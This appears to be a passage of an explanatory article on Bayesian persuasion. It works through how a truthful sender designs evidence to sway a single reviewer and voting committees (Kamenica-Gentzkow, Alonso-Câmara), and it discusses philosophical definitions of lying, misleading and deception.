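# Bayesian persuasion of voting bodies with truthful evidence

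## How a sender persuades one decision-maker by choosing the evidence

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party, called the sender, can influence another's decision by choosing what evidence the other will see. The sender wants a particular decision but cannot pay for it, make threats, or misreport the results. He can decide beforehand how to produce the evidence, such as which trial to run, which experts to call, or where to set the pass mark. The decision-maker knows what the sender wants and how he produces the evidence. The model is called Bayesian because she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability.

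*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its standard form, with one sender and one decision-maker. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) surveys later work, including applications to bank stress tests, school grades, police patrols, medical research and the persuasion of voters. Research on voting bodies, where a sender needs enough yes votes from a committee or an electorate, takes nearly all its methods from the case of one decision-maker. Even in that case, a sender who reports truthfully can win a fully rational person's approval twice as often as the facts would justify.

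### The set-up

Suppose a reviewer must approve or reject a proposal that is either beneficial or harmful. Economists call whichever is true the state of the world. Neither the reviewer nor the sender knows the state at the start, and both believe the proposal has a 30% chance of being beneficial. This starting probability is the prior. The reviewer considers approving a harmful proposal and rejecting a beneficial one equally bad mistakes, so she approves when she thinks the chance of benefit is at least 50%. The sender wants approval whatever the state.

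The sender's only tool is an evidence design, a rule that gives the probability of each result in each state. Examples are a laboratory test with known error rates and a plan to consult a particular panel of experts, if everyone knows how often such panels are wrong. In Kamenica's account, the sender first picks a design, and the reviewer sees which one. Chance then determines the state and, through the design, the result. The reviewer sees the result and decides.

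Commitment is the assumption that the sender carries out the design he announced and reports its result, whatever it is. An earlier working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2009) splits this into two promises: the sender will stay ignorant of whatever the design does not reveal, and he will disclose everything that it does. The closest real case is probably a clinical trial, since the major medical journals accept only trials that the researchers registered before enrolling anyone. Commitment is a strong assumption, and many later papers study how much of the theory holds without it.

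When the result arrives, the reviewer replaces her prior with a posterior, her probability after seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the number:

$$\Pr(\text{beneficial} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{result} \mid \text{beneficial}) \times \Pr(\text{beneficial})}{\Pr(\text{result})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the proposal is beneficial and the test gives this result. The denominator is the total probability of this result, whether or not the proposal is beneficial.

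### From 30% to 60%

Without evidence, the reviewer's belief stays at 30% and she always rejects. A test that passes every proposal doesn't help the sender, because a reviewer who knows that every proposal passes learns nothing from a pass and still rejects. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) explains that a result has no meaning beyond the posterior it produces.

If the sender instead chooses a perfect test, which passes every beneficial proposal and fails every harmful one, the reviewer's posterior is always 100% or 0%. She approves exactly the beneficial proposals, so under full information the sender wins approval 30% of the time.

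He can do better with a worse test. Let it pass every beneficial proposal, and let it also pass a harmful one with probability 3/7. The Bayes steps go like this:

1. The probability that a proposal is beneficial and passes is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.
2. The probability that it is harmful and passes is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3.
3. A pass therefore comes up with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the posterior after a pass is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. The reviewer approves.
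4. A fail comes up with probability 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. Only harmful proposals ever fail, so the posterior after a fail is 0%, and she rejects.

In a hundred typical proposals the counts are:

| Result | Beneficial | Harmful | Total | Posterior | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% | Approve |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% | Reject |

The reviewer approves 60% of proposals even though she knows that 70% are harmful and that the sender designed the test to get as many approvals as possible. Knowing this doesn't help her, because the test is exactly what he announced and a proposal that passes does have a 50% chance of being harmful. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, which has the same numbers, a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation gets a judge to convict 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty.

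The sender can gain because bad news does him no harm. Evidence that sometimes raises the reviewer's belief must sometimes lower it, but she was going to reject anyway. Moving her from 30% to 0% therefore loses him nothing, while moving her from 30% to 50% wins him the decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, quite generally, some evidence design makes the sender better off if the decision-maker is not already doing what he wants, small changes in her belief would not change her action, and there is some news he would want her to have.

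### Why he cannot get more than 60%

Bayes' rule puts one constraint on the sender. The average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior. In the example, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. This holds because the probability of a result multiplied by the posterior after it is the probability that the result occurs and the proposal is beneficial. The sum of these products over all results is the total probability that the proposal is beneficial, which is the prior.

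The probability of approval, $p$, can be at most 0.6. The reviewer's posterior is at least 50% whenever she approves and at least zero whenever she rejects, so her average posterior is at least $0.5p$. That average has to be 30%, so $0.5p \le 0.3$.

The sender reaches 0.6 only if every approval happens at a posterior of exactly 50% and every rejection at exactly 0%. Approval at a higher belief uses more of his limited supply of good news than he needs, and rejection at a belief above 0% means that some beneficial proposals are rejected when they could have been approved. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both properties for a much wider class of problems. Under the sender's best choice of evidence, the decision-maker takes the action he likes least only when she is certain that it is the right one, and at any less-than-certain belief she is indifferent between two actions.

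Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse: any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some evidence design. They show how to construct the design. The probability that the test gives a particular result in a particular state is the posterior probability of that state after the result, times the overall frequency of the result, divided by the prior probability of the state. For a pass on a harmful proposal, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is the 3/7 above.

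By the same argument, if the reviewer's prior is $q$ and she approves at a threshold $t$ above it, the sender can win approval with probability at most $q/t$. With a threshold of 50%, he can win 90% of the time if her prior is 45% but only 20% if it is 10%. If her prior is 30% and her threshold is 90%, he can win 33% of the time, barely more than the 30% a perfect test would give him.

### The concave closure

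Arguments like this one get awkward when there are more actions or the sender's payoff is more complicated. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method uses a graph. The horizontal axis shows $\mu$, the reviewer's probability that the proposal is beneficial, and the vertical axis shows $\hat v(\mu)$, the sender's expected payoff when the reviewer holds that belief. If the sender gets 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the graph is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 50% and at 1 for beliefs of 50% or more.

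Any two points on the graph, one on each side of the prior, represent a test with two results, each producing one of those beliefs. Because the beliefs must average to the prior, the prior's position between them fixes how often each result occurs. The sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two points. The perfect test is the line from belief 0% (height 0) to belief 100% (height 1), which has height 0.3 at the 30% prior. The line from belief 0% to belief 50%, where the step jumps to 1, is steeper and has height 0.6 at the prior. No line between two points of the graph passes higher there.

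Doing this at every possible prior traces out a new curve, the concave closure of the first:

$$V(\mu) = \sup\{\, z : (\mu, z) \in \mathrm{co}(\hat v) \,\}$$

Here $\mathrm{co}(\hat v)$ is the set of all weighted averages of points on the graph of $\hat v$, and $V(\mu)$ is the height of the highest such point at $\mu$. The sender's highest possible expected payoff is $V$ at the prior, so he gains from persuasion exactly when $V$ exceeds $\hat v$ there. In the reviewer example, $V$ equals $2\mu$ up to 50% and 1 beyond it, so the sender gains at every prior strictly between zero and 50%.

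If $\hat v$ is concave (bends downward), no line between two of its points rises above it, and the sender should reveal nothing. If it bends upward throughout, he should reveal everything. If it has a step like the reviewer's, he should reveal partial evidence. The method also works for a group whose members all see the same evidence, because the sender can plot the group's decision against the belief they share.

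Kamenica notes that the graph can be used to find the answer only when there are two or three possible states, because it cannot be drawn for more. Dughmi and Xu show that when the decision-maker chooses among many options whose payoffs are drawn independently from different distributions, even computing the sender's best achievable payoff exactly is intractable in general.

The idea is much older than the literature on persuasion. Kamenica traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, two of the game theorists whom the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained between 1966 and 1968. The worry was that American negotiating tactics might, over a series of conferences, reveal something about the American arsenal. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as a repeated game in which only one side knows the stakes, and they used the concave closure to solve one step of it. For decades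 the method stayed within the study of repeated games, and few people thought of applying it to trials or grades.

### When the reviewer is indifferent

At a posterior of exactly 50%, the reviewer is indifferent between approving and rejecting, and the 60% figure holds only if she approves. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume throughout that an indifferent decision-maker does what the sender would like. This seems a generous assumption for the result to depend on.

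The tie-breaking rule makes very little difference in this example. Suppose she rejects on a tie. The sender then passes slightly fewer harmful proposals, say 42% of them instead of 3/7 (about 42.9%). Of a hundred proposals, 30 beneficial and 29.4 harmful ones now pass, so the posterior after a pass is 50.5% and she strictly prefers to approve. He wins approval for 59.4% of proposals, and by passing a share of harmful proposals closer to 3/7 he can get as close to 60% as he likes without reaching it. Dughmi and Xu describe the prosecutor's problem this way. When the prior probability of guilt is one third, he should claim guilt for "just under half" of the innocent defendants, and he wins just under two thirds of the cases.

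*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, this kind of adjustment is available if every action is the single best choice at some belief. The reviewer meets this condition because approving is the single best choice above 50% and rejecting is the single best choice below it. The sender's payoff is therefore the same in every equilibrium, and the reviewer always resolves the tie in the sender's favor.

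They also give an example where the assumption matters a great deal. A judge can acquit a defendant, sentence him to life in prison or sentence him to death, and is indifferent between the two sentences. The prosecutor finds the death penalty immoral and would prefer an acquittal to an execution. The prior probability of guilt is 25%. If the judge breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favour by choosing life in prison, the prosecutor's best investigation secures a life sentence half the time. If the judge chooses death instead, the same investigation is the worst the prosecutor could choose, and he does best to produce no evidence. The prosecutor cannot fix this by adjusting the test, because the judge is indifferent between the two sentences whatever he believes about the defendant's guilt.

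### What the reviewer gets out of it

A lone Bayesian decision-maker cannot be worse off, on average, for having seen the sender's evidence. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) gives the standard reason that she can always ignore the result and do what she would have done without it. Her best response to any result is therefore at least as good as her default.

The reviewer need not be any better off, though. Without evidence she rejects everything and is right about 70 proposals in 100. With the test that is best for the sender, she approves the 30 beneficial proposals and rejects 40 of the harmful ones, so she is still right about 70. A perfect test would make her right about all 100. The sender's test is informative, but she gains nothing from it because after a fail she rejects, as she would have anyway, and after a pass she is indifferent between approving and rejecting.

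Instead of rejecting 30 beneficial proposals, she now approves 30 harmful ones. She considers these mistakes equally bad, so she is neither better nor worse off. Someone who has to live with the approved proposals, and who minds a harmful approval more than a missed benefit, would prefer the earlier mistakes.

The guarantee against harm holds generally, as long as the decision-maker understands the design and updates correctly. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* studies a decision-maker who updates with a systematic bias. The guarantee is not obvious in her case because she acts on a wrong belief. The paper includes a proposition that persuasion does not hurt her in its model, but adds that a sender who misjudges her bias may accidentally lead her to worse actions.

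The decision-maker's zero gain is less general and arises in cases like approval, where the sender wants the same answer in every state. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician picks a policy from a continuous range, and an interest group wants a policy that depends partly on the truth and partly on its own fixed preference. If the truth carries more than half the weight, the group's best study reveals everything and the politician gets the full benefit. If it carries less than half, the group commissions no study.

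The sender's monopoly on the evidence also matters. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, study several senders who each commit to a design before the decision-maker picks one to deal with. When the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, she gets the whole value of the information.

With a single sender, the reviewer can still change only her own standard for approval. If she could bind herself to approve only at 90%, the sender's best test would pass just one in 21 harmful proposals, and she would decide correctly on about 97% of all proposals. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a decision-maker with full power to commit could refuse the sender's favoured action unless she was certain it was right, and so force him to reveal everything. Without that power, a reviewer who cares about being right will want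 to approve a proposal that is 80% likely to be beneficial, and a sender who knows this will not use the more accurate test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow end their paper by remarking that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, this suggests that those people are not fully rational. Given the model's other assumptions, this inference is sound for one person deciding alone. It does not hold for people who decide by vote, because public evidence can leave even fully rational voters worse off than they would be with no evidence.

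## What counts as truthful, and how it differs from not misleading

The sender in the approval example never makes a false statement or hides a result. Yet out of a hundred proposals, he gets 30 harmful ones approved, using a test he chose because it would pass them. Whether this counts as truthful depends on the definition, and research on persuasion uses at least three.

### Faithful reports, literal truths and beliefs that are right on average

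In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a truthful sender reports the result of an announced procedure, whatever it is. This part of commitment can be called faithful reporting. A single report doesn't show whether a sender has met this standard, because a sender could say "the proposal passed" after running one test or five.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, work with literal truth instead. In their model, a message can be any set of possible states that includes the true one. If the possible states are a, b and c, and the true state is a, the sender may say "a", "a or b", "a or c", or "a, b or c", which amounts to silence, but not "b or c". Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender, he knows the state before he speaks, and he picks the true statement that suits him best.

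The remaining meaning is that the listener's beliefs are right on average, in the sense that her posteriors average out to the prior. Bayes' rule guarantees this for every announced design, even one that involves lying, so it is not evidence that the sender is honest. Suppose the sender has no test but knows which proposals are beneficial. He has committed to calling all of those beneficial, along with a random 3/7 of the harmful ones, and the reviewer knows this. He lies on 30 of every 100 proposals, yet when he says "beneficial" her posterior is 50%, the same as after a pass. His reports give her exactly the same information as the noisy test.

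"Right" here also means right by the listener's own prior. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when two people start from different priors, each expects the other's posterior to fall between the two priors. Suppose an observer gives each proposal a 60% chance of being beneficial and the reviewer gives it 30%. The observer expects 77% of proposals to pass, so he expects the reviewer's posteriors to average about 39%. In his view, the test improves her beliefs but leaves them much too low.

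None of these standards requires the sender to provide the evidence the listener would have chosen, which for the reviewer would have been the perfect test.

### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying: making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be there. Under the traditional definition the prisoner lied, while someone who passes on a mistake in good faith did not. A rule that bans only false statements therefore differs slightly from a ban on lying, because it would allow the prisoner's statement and forbid the honest mistake.

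Several philosophers think a person can lie without intending to deceive anyone. On this view, a frightened witness who denies what the whole courtroom knows is still lying. Thomas Carson adds that a liar must vouch for the truth of what he says, so two hardened negotiators who each expect the other to misstate his best price are not lying to each other.

People can also mislead with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

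Silence is not a lie, unless the parties have agreed beforehand that it stands for a statement. Whether it can be deception is disputed. The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also count preventing someone from gaining a true belief, for example by hiding a page of the newspaper. Critics reply that this leaves a person ignorant, which is different from leaving her mistaken. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin as taking a position between these, that deliberate withholding is deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

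### Sobel's definitions

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) formalizes these ideas. The sender knows the state and chooses a message. Some messages have an accepted meaning, which is a claim that the state belongs to some set. Such a message is true if the set contains the true state and a lie if it doesn't. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. A message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. These definitions don't depend on how the listener reacts. A reference letter that overstates a candidate's abilities in the customary way is a lie, even if every employer discounts it and judges the candidate accurately.

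Deception, for Sobel, depends on what the listener comes to believe. Write $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ for her beliefs after message $m$. The message is deceptive in a given state if the sender could have sent another message $n$, one that leaves the true state some probability, such that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

where $p$ is less than 1 and $\rho$ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. In words, her beliefs after $m$ are a blend of what she would have believed after $n$ and something completely wrong.

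The approval example illustrates this if we assume for now that the sender knows the state and picks the result himself. When the proposal is harmful, a fail would make the reviewer certain that it is harmful, while a pass leaves her belief at 50%. Her belief after a pass is an equal mix of her belief after a fail and the false certainty that the proposal is beneficial, so the pass is deceptive, with $p = 1/2$. When the proposal is beneficial, the pass is not deceptive, because a fail would have moved her further from the truth.

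Sobel also defines a stricter version, under which a message is strongly deceptive if some other message would have moved the listener's beliefs straight towards the truth. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two states, but strong deception is rare when there are more.

A message is damaging if another message would have led the listener to a better decision in the actual state. A message can deceive without being damaging, as when a doctor spares a dying patient the details of a diagnosis. Sobel proves that when exactly one action is right in each state and all the wrong ones are equally worthless, a deceptive message never serves the listener better than the more accurate one would have.

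Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent. An alternative is to compare it with the listener's prior and call it deceptive only if it leaves her further from the truth than she started. Sobel rejects this, partly because it can leave the sender with no way to avoid deceiving. Partial disclosure usually improves on the prior, so it usually isn't deceptive by that standard, but it is deceptive in Sobel's sense if the sender could have disclosed everything.

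### Five cases

With a noisy test that has published error rates, like the one in the approval example, the sender reports the result faithfully and the reviewer's beliefs are right on average. Whether the report is literally true depends on its wording. "The proposal passed" is always true, but "the test shows that the proposal is beneficial" is false for half of the proposals that pass. Titova and Zhang's messages have no equivalent of a pass. Both kinds of proposal can pass, so the only set true of every pass is "beneficial or harmful", which rules nothing out. With only these two states, a sender who must speak literal truths but has made no commitment wins approval 30% of the time, because he will say "beneficial" whenever he can and the reviewer takes anything vaguer as a sign of harm.

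"The state is not c" is literally true whenever the state is a or b. Suppose that the three states are equally likely, the sender knows the state is a, and the listener believes him. Her probability for a rises from a third to a half. "The state is a" would have raised it to 100%, so the vaguer statement is deceptive in Sobel's sense. The same statement would not be deceptive if the sender had announced a procedure that finds out only whether the state is c and then reported its result, because he would have told her everything he knew. In some majority votes, reports that each rule out one of three states are enough for the sender to win every time.

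A requirement to tell the literal truth constrains a sender very little when there are many states he can group together. Suppose proposals come in a hundred equally likely kinds, 30 of them beneficial, and the sender can prove true statements about the kind. He lists the 30 beneficial kinds and 30 of the 70 harmful ones. Whenever a proposal is on the list, he proves that it is, and the reviewer approves it because it now has an even chance of being beneficial. The sender wins approval 60% of the time without a noisy test, using only true and checkable statements. Titova and Zhang prove that when the listener chooses between two actions and the states are rich enough, a sender limited to literal truth does as well as one with commitment.

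A bare recommendation to approve makes no claim about the proposal. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender never needs to say more than this, because whatever he can gain from an evidence design, he can also gain from one whose results are just recommended actions that the decision-maker follows. In the approval example, "pass" and "fail" could become "approve" and "reject" without changing anything. The reviewer follows a recommendation if, having received it, she can't do better by doing something else, a condition economists call obedience. When told to approve, she is exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats exhortations as something other than statements, so on the traditional definition "approve" cannot be a lie, although one can deceive with it. A rule that bans only false statements therefore doesn't restrict recommendations.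 The reviewer's only protection is the announced design, which lets her work out how often the sender recommends harmful proposals.

Suppose the sender can run either the perfect test or the noisy one, and he announces that he will run the noisy one. He hides no result, because the perfect test never takes place. Sobel suggests judging a sender with imperfect information on what he says about his own observations, and by this standard this sender tells the whole truth. But he has deliberately kept the reviewer from learning what the perfect test would have shown, and she would have chosen that test. Chisholm and Feehan would probably count this as deception, while their critics would say he has merely left her uninformed.

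A sender can mislead a reviewer by running several studies and showing her only a favorable one. Suppose he secretly runs the noisy test up to three times on each proposal, with independent errors, and shows the reviewer a pass as soon as he gets one. A harmful proposal now gets a pass with probability $1 - (4/7)^3$, or about 81%. Out of 100 proposals, he can show passes for 87, of which 57 are harmful. The reviewer thinks he ran the test once, so she believes each of the 87 has a 50% chance of being beneficial and approves them all. The real chance is about 35%. She decides correctly on 43 of the 100 proposals, but would have decided correctly on 70 by rejecting everything.

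Everything the sender told her was literally true, so he hasn't lied on the traditional definition. But he did not report faithfully, and her beliefs are no longer right on average, since her posteriors average 43% and her prior was 30%. On Ellin's view he has deceived her, because his silence led her to conclude that there was only one test.

This case lies outside the model because the announced design has to cover the whole procedure, including how many studies the sender runs and which results he shows. The model allows repeated testing, so if he had announced the three tries, they would have formed a single evidence design in which 81% of harmful proposals pass. The reviewer would have worked out the 35% and rejected the proposal.

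A listener who suspects selective reporting is harder to fool. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who runs experiments in private and chooses which to disclose. The listener's posteriors can be the same as under commitment, because she allows for the selection.

### Whether an announced design can deceive

Some writers hold that the sender cannot deceive a reviewer who updates correctly if he announces everything, including the error rates, what he wants, and the fact that he chose the test to get it. She believes that a proposal that passes has a 50% chance of being harmful, and it does. Sobel reports that Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani treat deception as inducing false beliefs, which cannot happen when everyone correctly anticipates everyone else's strategy. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis similarly grant that a predator's imitation of its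 prey's mating signal seems deceptive but deny that it is, since "not all sneaky behavior" counts, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) likewise distinguishes persuasion under commitment from models in which one party may give the others a false picture of the situation.

Sobel disagrees. He thinks a fully rational listener can be deceived in a particular case even if she is not deceived on average. She may know that this will happen from time to time and be unable to prevent it except by ignoring the sender. Engineers also use "deception" this way. The models of deception in *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) include ones in which one side commits to a strategy that the other side knows. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* argues that Fallis and Lewis give up too much for a tidy definition.

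Much of this depends on who picks the message. Sobel's sender knows the state and could have said something more accurate. A sender who has committed to a test doesn't know which proposals are harmful, and which of them pass is random. When a harmful proposal passes, he has no more accurate report to give. If he deceives anyone, he does so when he chooses the test. He knows then that the noisy test will never leave the reviewer's beliefs closer to the truth than the perfect one would, and will often leave them further away.

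"Deceive" still seems the wrong word, because nothing she believes is false. "Manipulate" is harder to rule out, because manipulation may not require a false belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the word when they ask whether a sender can gain even if the receiver understands his "intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". In the sender's defense, the reviewer knows everything about the test and loses nothing by it. But this defense depends on her deciding alone. A member of a voting body can ignore the evidence, but she can't make the other members ignore it, and the outcome of their votes affects her too.

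## Public evidence that wins a different majority each time

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows how a sender can exploit the members' power over one another even though he shows them all the same evidence.

The model extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's to a group that chooses between the status quo and a proposal, which passes if it gets at least a quota of $k$ votes. The sender's evidence is public, so all members see the result before voting. They start from the same prior and understand the design of the evidence equally well, so they always share the same posterior. They differ only in how much each gains or loses from the proposal in each state. Rejection gives everyone zero, and a member votes yes if she expects at least zero from approval.

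A winning coalition is a group of members large enough to meet the quota. Alonso and Câmara say that the sender targets different winning coalitions. He does this by designing the evidence so that each possible result convinces a different coalition, and everyone sees the same result.

### Three members and three states

Their first example has three members, A, B and C, who decide by majority, so the quota is two. There are three equally likely states. In each state the proposal is good for one member and bad for the other two:

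| Member | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

With no evidence, each member expects (1.1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.3 from the proposal, so all three vote no and it fails. With full evidence, they learn who the winner is, and the two losers vote the proposal down.

The sender can still get the proposal approved every time. He designs a test that detects the true state and publicly rules out one of the other two, chosen at random. Suppose the result is "not c". The members now know that the state is a or b, with a 50% chance of each. A and B each expect 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.05 from the proposal, so they vote yes. C knows that she will lose 1, so she votes no, and the proposal passes by two votes to one. If the result is "not b", A and C pass it, and if the result is "not a", B and C do.

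Each result comes up a third of the time. A gains a little, on average, after two of them and loses 1 after the third, so before the result arrives she expects

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.05) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.05) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -0.3$$

The same holds for B and C. This is exactly what each would have expected from approving the proposal with no evidence, which all three would have refused to do. Because the proposal passes in every state, the evidence can't have made approval better for anyone on average. Every report is true, nobody misunderstands the procedure, and the two members who vote yes are right to do so given what they know.

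Unlike the lone reviewer, A can't protect herself by ignoring the evidence. If she always votes no, she blocks the proposal after "not b" and "not c", when she would have gained 0.05 on average, but it still passes after "not a", when she loses 1. Her expected payoff therefore falls from −0.30 to −0.33.

Two members, such as A and B, could stop the sender by promising always to vote no. The proposal would then never pass, and nobody would lose anything. But when the result is "not c", both would rather approve, and nothing in the model holds them to the promise. Alonso and Câmara see a similar problem with a promise to keep the status quo unless the sender provides full evidence, because a majority would want to break it after strong but incomplete evidence for the proposal.

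A also learns nothing from considering when her vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome given how the others vote. In many models of voting, a member can learn something by asking what must be true if she is pivotal, because the others know things she doesn't. Here nobody has private information, and everyone has seen the same result, so A can already work out how B and C will vote. Alonso and Câmara therefore assume that each member votes for whichever option she expects to be better for her. This assumption also excludes outcomes in which everyone votes no only because a single yes vote would change nothing.

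If A decided alone, she would approve when she thought state a had at least a 47.6% chance (1 / 2.1). Her prior is 33.3%, so the sender could win at most 70% of the time, and she would break even on average. With three members voting, he wins every time, and each member loses on average.

The example depends on the winner gaining at least as much as each loser loses. If the gain were 0.9 instead of 1.1, a member would vote yes only if she gave her own state a chance of more than 50%. Two members can't both do that, so public evidence would never get two votes. At any gain between 1 and 2, the sender wins every time. Each member's expected loss falls from a third when the gain is 1 to zero when the gain is 2, where they would approve without evidence. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example with seven voters in which the sender can never win with public evidence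 but always wins with private evidence, which shows each voter her own result.

### The beliefs that meet the quota

Alonso and Câmara's general method is geometric. When there are three states, a belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the center stands for equal chances of all three. A member's expected payoff at a belief $q$ is

$$\sum_\theta q_\theta\, \delta_\theta$$

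where $q_\theta$ is the probability of state $\theta$ and $\delta_\theta$ is what she gains or loses from the proposal in that state. The points where this sum is zero lie on a straight line, and she votes yes on one side of it. Her approval beliefs are therefore a convex set, which means that if she approves at two beliefs, she also approves at every mixture of them.

The win set, $W_k$, contains the beliefs at which at least $k$ members vote yes. It is the union of the regions where all members of some coalition of $k$ approve. Each region is convex because it is an intersection of convex sets, but the union may not be. In the first example, it consists of three small patches, one in the middle of each side of the triangle. For instance, A and B both approve only if states a and b each have a probability of at least 47.6%, which leaves at most 4.8% for c, so their patch is at the edge between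 a and b. The prior, at the center of the triangle, is outside all three patches.

These gaps don't matter to the sender, because he can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. If the prior is a weighted average of winning beliefs, he can always move the members to one of those beliefs, and the proposal passes for certain. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the win set, written $\mathrm{co}(W_k)$. In the first example, the prior is the average of "not a", "not b" and "not c", so it lies in the hull and the sender always wins.

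When there are only two states, such as beneficial and harmful, and every member prefers to approve beneficial proposals, the sender cannot target different majorities. Suppose three members need a 50%, a 60% and a 90% chance of benefit before they vote yes, and the quota is two. The proposal passes exactly when the second member approves it, so the sender only has to persuade her that the chance of benefit is at least 60%. With a 30% prior, he wins half the time. Alonso and Câmara (2019), in *On-Line Appendix*, call a member like her a representative voter. She breaks even, the first member gains, and the third loses because the others approve proposals that she considers too risky. A member can thus lose from public evidence even without targeting, but only if the evidence alone convinces someone else in the group.

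### A collective experiment and a targeted one

If the prior lies outside the convex hull, the sender can't win every time. Alonso and Câmara show that he can then maximize his chance of winning by running two experiments in sequence.

The first, which they call the collective experiment, has a good result and a bad one. The bad result ends the matter, because enough members to block the proposal are then certain, like the lone reviewer after a fail, that the state is one in which they would reject it. The good result moves the members from the prior to a belief in the convex hull. Write $p$ for the prior, $q^-$ for the belief after the bad result and $q^+$ for the belief after the good one. The three lie on a straight line because the two posteriors must average to the prior. If $d$ is the distance between two beliefs, then

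$$\Pr(\text{approval}) = \frac{d(p, q^-)}{d(p, q^-) + d(p, q^+)}$$

The sender picks the line that makes this fraction largest, so he wants the good belief close to the prior and the bad one far from it. The lone reviewer's prior was 30 points above the bad belief and 20 points below the good one, so the formula gives 60%, as before.

The sender runs the second, targeted experiment only after the good result. The resulting belief may not be in the win set, so he splits it into beliefs that are in it, each of which persuades some winning coalition. He can combine the two experiments into one test with several results. According to the *On-Line Appendix*, he never needs more results than there are states, nor more than one for each possible winning coalition plus one for rejection.

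In the first example the sender skips the collective experiment, because the prior is already in the hull. The second example uses both.

### Members who would agree if they knew the truth

In the first example, the members have conflicting interests, since in every state one of them wins and two lose. Alonso and Câmara's second example removes this conflict, yet a majority still loses. All the members rank the states in the same order, and they would all vote the same way if they knew the state.

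The published version of the example is a set of diagrams without numbers. The working-paper version, Alonso and Câmara (2014), in *Persuading Voters*, has numbers for two members, A and B, when one yes vote is enough. Adding a third member, C, who is easier to please than either of them, and raising the quota to two gives an example of the published kind:

| State | Prior | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
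| Good | 20% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mediocre | 10% | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Bad | 70% | −6 | −2 | −1 |

All three want to approve good proposals and reject the rest. With no evidence they reject everything. With full evidence they approve the 20% that are good, and each gains 0.2 on average.

If A decided alone, passing all the good proposals would give her an expected gain of 0.2. The sender can use up this gain by also passing proposals she dislikes, and he does best to start with those she dislikes least. Passing every mediocre proposal lowers her expected gain by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The remaining 0.15 leaves room for only 2.5 percentage points of bad proposals, because she loses 6 from each. In total he wins 20% + 10% + 2.5% = 32.5% of the time. The same calculation for B also gives 32.5%, though she loses more than A from mediocre proposals and less from bad ones. Alonso and Câmara prove that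 the best design for a single decision-maker always has this form. The sender passes everything better than a cutoff state and nothing worse, and the decision-maker breaks even.

With the three members voting, he can do better. C votes yes whenever A or B does, so he needs to convince only one of those two at a time. Out of 1,000 proposals, his best test gives these results:

| Result | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Total | Votes for |
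|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not bad" | 50 | 100 | 0 | 150 | A and C |
| "Not mediocre" | 150 | 0 | 75 | 225 | B and C |
| "Bad" | 0 | 0 | 625 | 625 | None |

After "not bad", A's expected payoff from approval is (50 × 1 − 100 × 0.5) / 150 = 0, so she is just willing to approve. After "not mediocre", B's is (150 × 1 − 75 × 2) / 225 = 0, so she is just willing too. The proposal passes 37.5% of the time.

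The collective experiment separates the 375 proposals that will pass from the 625 that won't. Learning that a proposal is among the 375 is good news to all three members, but on that evidence alone only C would vote yes. Of the 375, 200 are good, 100 are mediocre and 75 are bad, so on average A expects to lose 0.8 and B 0.27.

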